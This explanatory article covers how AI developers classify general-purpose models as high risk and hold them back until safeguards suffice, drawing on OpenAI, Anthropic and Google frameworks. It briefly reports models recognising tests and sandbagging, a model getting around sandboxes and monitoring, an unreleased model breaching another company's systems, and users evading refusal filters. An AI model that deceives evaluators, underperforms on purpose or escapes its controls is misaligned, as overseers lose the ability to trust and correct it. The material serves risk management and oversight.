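# Halting or Restricting Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models Classed as High Risk Before Mitigation

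## What it means to class a model as high risk and contain it

Halting deployment before mitigation is an AI risk management practice in which a developer withholds a powerful model until safeguards reduce its risk to a level the developer accepts. The developer first tests the model without safeguards and estimates how much harm it could help someone cause. If the safeguards fall short, the developer keeps the model inside the company or releases it only to certain users for certain tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies have published versions of this practice in policies called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable current models.

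*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A mitigation, or safeguard, is anything that lowers the risk from such a model. Developers filter what users type and what the model returns, watch for abuse, limit who gets access, and train models to refuse harmful requests. They also guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

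### Why capability counts as well as intended use

A regulator can judge a program that reads X-rays largely by its purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. For example, a model that can find flaws in a programmer's own code can also find them in a stranger's code. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who draft safety standards, notes that these models often have competence beyond their intended use and that users can redirect them just by rewording a prompt. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can go further and bring out abilities that the first developer never anticipated, and it costs far less than the original training.

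Developers class a model by what it can do. They describe an ability that would matter to an attacker, called a capability threshold, and test whether the model has it. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels.

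Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability determines its risk level, but its intended use still matters later, when the developer chooses safeguards to suit a particular proposed deployment. Offering a model to vetted laboratories requires different safeguards from offering it to the public. Publishing the weights also changes the testing, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model, and OpenAI says its testers should do the same. A developer who changes the release plan may therefore have to redo the assessment even if the model is the same.

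### The hazards, and how large a harm has to be

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Eleven name biological or chemical weapons among their hazards, at least ten name cyberattack, and six name AI that speeds up AI research. The harm from the last would be indirect. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and the risks they bring could arrive faster than the company's oversight can identify and deal with them.

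Loss of control appears less consistently. Naver and xAI list it by name, and Google DeepMind lists the related danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions, which it calls misalignment. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not track loss of control as a separate category, but it calls for safeguards against both misaligned models and malicious users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, gives loss of control its own heading and defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades the controls of its developer or user.

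OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same order of economic damage but referred only to severe harm or death to "many individuals". The 2026 companion document, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes much smaller risks, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI therefore uses two thresholds, and the lower financial figure is less than a hundredth of the higher one.

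A hazard must meet several criteria besides size to be on OpenAI's 2025 list. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of these criteria, the company took political persuasion off the list and left it to its usage rules and investigations. The criteria also narrow what "high risk" means. A model below every threshold may still help fraudsters or give bad medical advice, but OpenAI handles such harms through other policies, and they do not trigger the hold that this process imposes.

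### From first test to possible withdrawal

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that seems unusually good at biology. Its testers first remove the safeguards, or use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and give it the best tools they have. They call this capability elicitation, and it aims to approximate what a determined adversary could get from the model. A refusal would tell them little about that, since an attacker might later find a prompt that gets around it. OpenAI treats even a thorough result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because techniques for getting more out of a finished model keep improving.

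The results go to whoever assigns the risk level. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads them in a Capabilities Report and weighs them with other evidence. The outcome is the pre-mitigation risk level, which often reflects uncertainty about what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI likewise says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A "high" rating can therefore mean that the developer could not show the risk was lower. This is cautious, but it makes the label weak evidence that anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability.

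While the model is held back, engineers add safeguards and test them, and the company makes its case in a document that OpenAI calls a Safeguards Report and others call a safety case. The document covers each way the harm could happen, the protections against it, the evidence of how well they work, and an estimate of the risk that remains, known as residual or post-mitigation risk.

Readers of these policies easily confuse the assessment of a model's capability with the assessment of its remaining risk. Safeguards usually leave capability unchanged, and OpenAI says that lowering risk does not generally require lowering capability. A model can therefore stay at High for its whole life and still go on sale, because the second assessment covers whether people can access the capability and do severe harm with it in a given deployment. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a moral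 question. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this arguably the hardest step in the process, and argue that under European law a company's engineers and managers should not settle the moral part alone.

If the company judges the safeguards sufficient, it can release the model. Otherwise, it can offer the model on narrower terms, ask for more testing, strengthen the safeguards or keep holding the model back. Users find weaknesses that testers missed, so developers monitor use after release and revisit the safeguards when they find evidence that these are not working. As a last resort, a company can withdraw the model. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR reproduces provides for replacing a model with a less capable one until the required protections are ready.

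### Development, internal deployment and external deployment

A model can do harm well before the product launch that the word "deployment" suggests. Development covers training and testing. Internal deployment begins when the company starts using the model itself, for instance as an agent that writes code and has access to company systems. External deployment makes the model available to outsiders through a chatbot, through a paid interface for software developers, or as downloadable weights.

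During development, the obvious danger is that someone steals the model's weights. METR points out that merely possessing a capable model can pose a risk if security is too weak to prevent this. Internal deployment adds the danger that the model misuses its access, which is why OpenAI's framework covers significant agents used only inside the company. External deployment adds the danger of misuse by large numbers of outside users.

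An unreleased model can harm others besides its owner. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities involving a different unreleased model, Astra, if those activities did not yet meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had designated any model Critical. A regulation that takes effect only at public release would have covered neither event.

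### Two meanings of containment

In its narrow sense, containment means keeping possession of the model and limiting what it can reach. Part of this is ordinary computer security for the weights, such as encrypting them, limiting access to a few people and logging who does what. Other measures are more specific to AI. Gipiškis and colleagues describe hardware that caps the speed of a data centre's outgoing connections, so that copying the weights would take long enough for someone to notice, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing a model with little or no network access. The measures OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026 mostly fit this narrow sense. They included isolated testing, restricted tools and stronger protection of the weights.

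In its wide sense, containment covers every step from the first hold to a possible withdrawal, including limits on users and the response when something goes wrong. It depends on containment in the narrow sense because, as METR notes, safeguards on deployment work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Anyone who obtains a copy can run it without filters or monitoring and train the refusals away. The developer cannot recall that copy, so a company that publishes its weights or has them stolen loses most of its later options at once.

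The 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues has separate entries for limiting the scope of deployment, releasing a model gradually, giving access only through a controlled interface, sandboxing, and protecting the weights, but no entry called "containment and response". They describe each measure and deliberately leave out when to use it. They say only in the closing discussion that providers should have procedures for deciding whether to stop a deployment when a model fails fundamental risk assessments, even against competing interests. Someone drafting a standard can take the measures from the catalogue but will have to look elsewhere, chiefly in the companies' own frameworks, for the order in which to apply them and the conditions that should trigger them.

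### Where the practice came from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave an early general statement of the rule in its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Under the framework, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The rule has no capability threshold for determining when a catastrophic risk is present. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) observed that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance, and recommended a supplement for general-purpose AI. The framework is also voluntary, although Barrett and colleagues expected that insurers and courts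 might come to look for reasonable use of it as a sign of due care.

Companies supplied the thresholds. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. OpenAI's came in December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical both before and after mitigation, and that the score after mitigation would govern release. The two-stage assessment dates from then, though OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" labels in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions.

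In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published protocols. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. These commitments vary widely in strength. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment over any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while the xAI passage METR cites sets thresholds for particular tests, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries.

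*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is the full version of the supplement to NIST's framework, produced as a project of the University of California, Berkeley. It repeats the NIST stop rule and ties it to a go/no-go decision that managers already have to make before each major stage of development or deployment, or each major investment in one. Before making that decision, the developer checks or updates a minimum list of steps. These include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, having outsiders or staff attack the model to find dangerous capabilities, and putting controls such as staged release in place. The profile improves on the NIST rule alone because the developer has to consider stopping before it spends the money, not only once the danger is plain.

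Most of these arrangements remain voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds it first drew up in 2023.

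## Classifying the model before safeguards are applied

Large developers constantly produce new versions of their models, many of which differ little from the last, so before assigning a risk level a developer has to decide whether a model needs testing. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what agents can do, and any old model whose conditions of use have changed enough to make earlier reports outdated. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model that fell below High, or for a smaller model trained to imitate it, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

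Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. A later version gets another one only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Staff judge this from the version's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) after a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Both companies decide for themselves whether an update is large enough to test. To check that judgment, a regulator would need records of the updates the company decided not to test, as well as the finished test reports.

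### Testing the model an attacker might have

OpenAI's testers want a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may require preparing a separate "helpful-only" variant. When testers use the ordinary version, they can correct its score for refusals, and this correction can change whether the score passes a warning threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%.

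This adjustment gives an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead. The two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of OpenAI's 60 questions correctly, declined 16 and got 6 wrong, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold, but anyone comparing scores from two companies needs to know which correction each used.

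Removing refusals does not always improve a model's score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, so OpenAI reported the higher figure. OpenAI also runs the model at its most powerful settings and gives it scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure.

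In 2023 OpenAI planned to go further by fine-tuning a version of the model for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards, so that testers would face the "worst known case". Since 2025 it has matched its testing effort to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, it plans to include fine-tuning in its tests of models whose weights it will publish. The newer approach takes less work and is reasonable as long as outsiders can reach the model only through the company's servers. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model into a form that OpenAI never tested, so a developer that tests this way is also relying on its own security.

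### From automated scores to a judgment

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it can rerun for every release. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. One test has 322 SecureBio questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and the model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. When SecureBio gave the questions to 36 virologists, they scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of those experts' scores.

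An exam score is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skill, especially skill learned by doing, is one of the main obstacles for such a novice, so it tests whether a model can diagnose failed experiments. A model might do that well and still be unable to guide a novice through the practical work. For stronger evidence, OpenAI uses "deep dives", in which specialists attack the model or advise on the results, outside organisations run their own assessments, and some studies take place in a working laboratory.

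Many such studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, and the difference between the groups is called uplift. One of the sample studies OpenAI sketched in 2023 would give some biology undergraduates a search engine alone and others a search engine and GPT. That design suits a threshold about helping novices but is less useful for one about what a model can do alone. In its expert-led cyber tests of Astra, OpenAI let its specialists supervise the model and check its work but forbade them to give it ideas, because it wanted to measure what Astra could do without human guidance.

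AI research is a special case because the developer can observe a model's effect on its own staff. Google makes its tests for dangerous biology and hacking conservative because it assumes that outsiders may work harder than its testers to get these capabilities out of a model. It does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort than it does into AI research, so it may also judge the risk from models speeding up AI research by using its own records of how much they have sped up the company's work.

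After reviewing the results and the soundness of each test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. This procedure is better at correcting false alarms than at catching misses. The group can order more work to check a score that crosses its indicative threshold, but if every score stays below, it may recommend no further action, and an automated test that underrates the model could then go uncorrected.

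### A separate level for each hazard

OpenAI gives a model separate levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. In 2023 it explained that separate ratings let specialists design tests for their own field and let engineers aim safeguards at the hazard that needs them. It also noted that abilities in different fields may grow at different rates, which is why its commitments took effect when the level rose in any one category. If OpenAI averaged the levels, a low level in biology could offset a dangerously high one in hacking.

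A model's highest risk rating in any category governs what the developer may do with the whole model. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, High for biology and below High for self-improvement, and the Critical rating triggered safeguards that apply even inside the company. Ratings can also differ between versions of one model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattack and High for biology, but that only the larger one, Astra, reached High for self-improvement.

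The hazards are not fully independent, which is another reason to let the highest risk level determine a model's overall classification. OpenAI points out that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it. The company could then lose its ability to track all the other risks.

Developers can also change the thresholds. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025, a model has qualified if it can do so in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The newer threshold is easier to meet. It is also easier to test, because the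 old one required trying a model on all software, which nobody could do. In biology, a model that enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat counted as High in 2023. The 2025 High level refers only to helping novices with known threats. A model that enables an expert to develop a new threat now counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, in which case the model is classed as Critical. Because the same label can stand for different abilities in different years, a regulator who attaches duties to "High" or "Critical" should specify the framework version or describe the ability.

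For self-improvement, OpenAI defines the levels by a model's effect on research. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach Critical by cutting the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 figure for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A developer that waited for it would have worked at that dangerous speed for months before classifying the model, so OpenAI pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than humans.

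### When to test again

A classification describes the model at the time of the test, and training may continue afterwards. In 2023 OpenAI proposed to test before, during and after training, and to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major breakthrough in methods occurred. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for methods that get more out of the same hardware. A sixteenfold increase in effective compute would require about four rounds of tests, however long the increase took.

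The 2025 framework ties testing mainly to deployments. Every covered model undergoes automated tests before release, and periodic deep dives check that those tests still measure the right thing. During training, OpenAI selects a version for assessment if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI attributes the change to more frequent releases and to advances in reasoning that can unlock new abilities with less training. A rule based only on compute could miss such a jump in abilities, although the 2023 rule also covered breakthroughs in methods. But an auditor can check whether compute has doubled much more easily than whether a forecast was reasonable.

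Google uses early-warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It sets an alert threshold below each of these levels. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment is due. The gap between the threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer, and its size should depend on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. For example, if the critical level corresponds to a score of 70 and models gain about 10 points between assessments, an alert at 60 gives just enough warning. If models start improving twice as fast, Google has to lower the threshold to 50 or test twice as often, and its framework allows both.

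Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattack in 2025. The company reported that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. Google DeepMind released the model, planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. A score above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, by contrast, suggests that the model under test may already have reached the capability level of concern. Google's system gives engineers more time to build safeguards, some of which, such as stronger protection of the weights, take a long time.

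After an alert, Google's staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets a company relax the threshold after a model has reached it. Outsiders can tell whether the company fixed a poorly set threshold or weakened its standards only if it publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons.

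### When tests cannot rule a level out

Precautionary classification means giving a model the higher risk level when testers cannot rule it out. The case for doing so depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as putting unneeded safeguards on a harmless one, caution is the better choice once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%.

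In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of security and deployment measures for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had it. Part of its evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who did not. This is a large effect on written plans, but it does not show how many participants could have carried them out.

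In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company treated it as High for biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same position on GPT-5 the next month in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

In a more recent case, OpenAI published the scores behind Astra's September 2026 biology rating. Astra beat the indicative threshold on the virology questions and on a set of unpublished laboratory protocols, where it scored 48% against a threshold of 36.4%. It passed the test of unwritten practical knowledge only after the correction for refusals. It failed on published protocols, scoring 41%, or 45% with the correction, against a threshold of 54%. Because Astra passed three of the four tests, OpenAI decided to treat it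 as High as a precaution, although the company suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy and said laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level for biology. Astra did not exceed the indicative threshold on any of the four newer tests used for that level, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI's conclusion depends on thresholds that it calls preliminary and expects to revise. For the three newest tests, it says that setting a threshold was difficult and that it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

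In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It said it held the second view "with some uncertainty", and released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Anthropic chose the higher level in 2025 because it was uncertain, but did not do so in 2026. The two decisions are compatible if the company had better evidence against the danger the second time. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's states how much doubt should be enough to move a model up a level, and both rely on the judgment of the people who decide.

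A convincing case for ruling out a risk level identifies an ability that the model would need to reach that level but lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, placing them below Critical for cyberattack because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets on their own. By August, OpenAI was unsure whether another model, Astra, was also below Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it was following its 2025 approach to biology but had not yet classified Astra as Critical. This timing matters to regulators because a duty that begins at formal classification would have started weeks after OpenAI had paused some of its own work on the model.

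### Errors in the tests and the margins they call for

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. In 2023 OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much more effective way of prompting. They then forecast that a model still in training will reach Critical risk within six months, and the company responds before training ends. A developer should therefore set its warning score below the level it considers dangerous, by at least as much as it expects elicitation to improve before the next test, and retest old models when a better technique appears.

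A METR template for a "pre-frontier" safety policy leaves a wide margin. A model counts as below the hazard thresholds only if it scores under the limit on every listed benchmark, and the limits are "significantly below human expert performance". By contrast, three of OpenAI's four thresholds for High biology are at about the 80th percentile of experts, so a model could match a typical virologist on the virology test without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's panel can still rate such a model High on other evidence, but the automated warning would come late.

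Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI retired two of its tests for High cyber capability for this reason before it classified Astra. A saturated test can still support the conclusion that a model has reached the level the test was built for, but it gives no information about the level above. A developer should have a harder test ready before the old one is saturated, because otherwise it has no good grounds for ruling out the higher level.

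Leaked answers raise scores. A model's training text may contain a test's answers. In one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known flaw in a browser component and asked for a working exploit. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different published one and used it to break in. The test setup can also reveal answers. In a protein test, OpenAI asked models to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some versions inferred that only one would because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

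Inflated scores mostly cost money, because they lead to safeguards that a model may not need. They become dangerous if a developer gets used to dismissing high scores as inflated. The remedy is to test the model on material it cannot have seen. For cyberattack, OpenAI built such a test from security flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. For biology, it uses unpublished laboratory data. It also dropped a DNA-design test graded by other AI models, because a high score might show only that Astra had learned to copy the graders' mistakes.

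A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which developers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Sandbagging undermines classification because a developer would use a low score as evidence for keeping a model at a lower level. OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes the problem or classifying the model by a cautious upper estimate of what it would have scored without sandbagging.

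It can be hard to tell why a model's scores fell. In recent results, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests for High biology, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. The two groups may instead have measured different skills, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Until the cause is known, lower scores give a developer little reason to lower the model's level.

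## Reassessing the risk after safeguards are applied

Most safeguards leave a model's capability unchanged, so the assessment after safeguards has to measure the residual risk that people will reach that capability and do severe harm with it in a given deployment. A few safeguards do reduce the capability. OpenAI lists two: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and "unlearning", which erases specific knowledge from a finished model. How a developer should measure a safeguard's effect depends partly on whether the safeguard removes a capability or only blocks access to it.

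### A second score on the same tests

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to score risk before and after mitigation by running the same tests on each model with and without mitigations. The framework's sample scorecard describes an imaginary model whose autonomy risk falls from Medium to Low. The model can complete some freelance jobs advertised online before mitigation, but its success rate is 0% afterwards.

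This design lets outsiders check a developer's assessment. An auditor with access to both versions can rerun the tests, and a fixed cut-off for release leaves a company little room to argue that its own product is safe enough. Regulators could also compare developers' scores, as long as the tests were the same.

If capability tests are rerun after safeguards are applied, a model that declines every dangerous question scores zero, even if a simple trick would make it answer. OpenAI intended its testers to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation as well, which would include trying to get around the refusals. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the method "totally inadequate" because safeguards usually work when a user just asks the question and often fail when the user tries to evade them. In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI similarly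 describes rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach".

Retesting the model also does not measure safeguards that operate outside it. OpenAI said in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, but neither that limit nor a ban on abusive accounts would change the model's test score. A developer that followed the method literally could therefore get no credit for an effective ban, even though it could get full credit for a refusal that is easy to bypass.

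Capability tests can still measure how much ability a model retains when someone evades its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, tested Claude Opus 4 on a benchmark of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two methods of evading an earlier set of filters. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore end up with a weaker assistant. The researchers warn against relying on this, because the loss varied so much between the two methods that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

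### From a score to an argument

In 2025 OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the scorecard became the Capabilities Report and that a separate Safeguards Report covers the protections. The company now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm in the proposed deployment.

For each safeguard in the report, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it has to reach. As in any safety case, the main claim, that the deployment is safe enough, depends on narrower claims, each supported by evidence. For malicious users, OpenAI suggests three narrower claims: users cannot get the dangerous help at all, monitors stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or the people with access are trustworthy. For every known route to severe harm, at least one of these claims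 has to hold. A developer can thus tolerate some successful evasions if it can show that its monitors catch the users responsible in time, which it cannot show by retesting the model.

The evidence can also be specific to the safeguard. OpenAI's examples include how many resources testers need to break the refusals, how quickly engineers fix a newly discovered weakness, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measurements provide much more information about a working system than a test score does, but they can't be combined into a single number.

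OpenAI's announcement promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently" minimise risk, but the framework is weak on this point because it does not say how strong the evidence has to be. Two panels could read the same report and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the standard is so vague that it would fit any level of dangerous capability.

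The standard for sufficient safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's panel considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's. A regulator reviewing a Safeguards Report should therefore ask how effective the company required each safeguard to be, and whether it set that level before or after seeing the results.

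OpenAI also asks for evidence about harm a model might cause on its own initiative. A developer might argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. The commentary doubts the claims about values and instructions, because OpenAI would accept the model's behaviour in tests as evidence for them. For example, a model that did something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without an incident, but would cause about 100 incidents in a million real tasks. A model that recognised the tests could behave well in them and cause harm more often in real use.

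Claims about access are easier to check, because an engineer can test directly whether a model can reach the internet. OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", in which testers run the model against a weakened version of the security controls. If the model cannot break the weak version, the company has some reason to trust the full one.

### Fixing the tolerance in advance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose defining "sufficient" before the results come in, using methods adapted from aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, ideally stated as the probability of a given amount of harm per year. It then chooses key risk indicators, which measure signs of danger (such as a model's score on a hacking test), and key control indicators, which measure how well the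 safeguards work (such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past them).

The three quantities constrain one another. If R(k, m) is the risk from a model with capability k and safeguards of strength m, and T is the tolerance, the developer needs

R(k, m) ≤ T.

Once the tolerance is fixed and the capability measured, this inequality gives the weakest safeguards the developer may use. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

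Safeguards have to remove a larger share of the risk as models become more dangerous. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance of some disaster each year, and the company's tolerance is 0.5%. The safeguards have to remove 90% of the risk. If the next model would create a 10% chance, they have to remove 95%, which halves the share of the risk they can leave. A company that kept the same safeguards would exceed its tolerance even though the safeguards themselves had not deteriorated.

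If a developer cannot achieve the required control, Campos and colleagues would pause development until it can. They add that few strong safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers often have to limit the model's capability instead. They also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure grows as release approaches.

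Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind. Each company was instead setting one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was.

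R is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can draw on the records of millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted weapons. Campos and colleagues propose breaking each scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate the probability of each step, but they concede that linking capabilities to risk in numbers remains hard. The results could look far more precise than they are. Even so, regulators could now require companies to write down a rough risk tolerance in advance, which would let outsiders see when a company changes how much risk it will accept.

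### What a 99% filter stops

Whatever the tolerance, a developer has to convert the measured strength of a safeguard into a chance of harm. An illustrative calculation shows why an impressive percentage can mislead. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

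1 − 0.99^n.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63%. A filter that stops 99.9% would cut that chance to about 10%, and keeping it below 1% would require one that stops about 99.99%.

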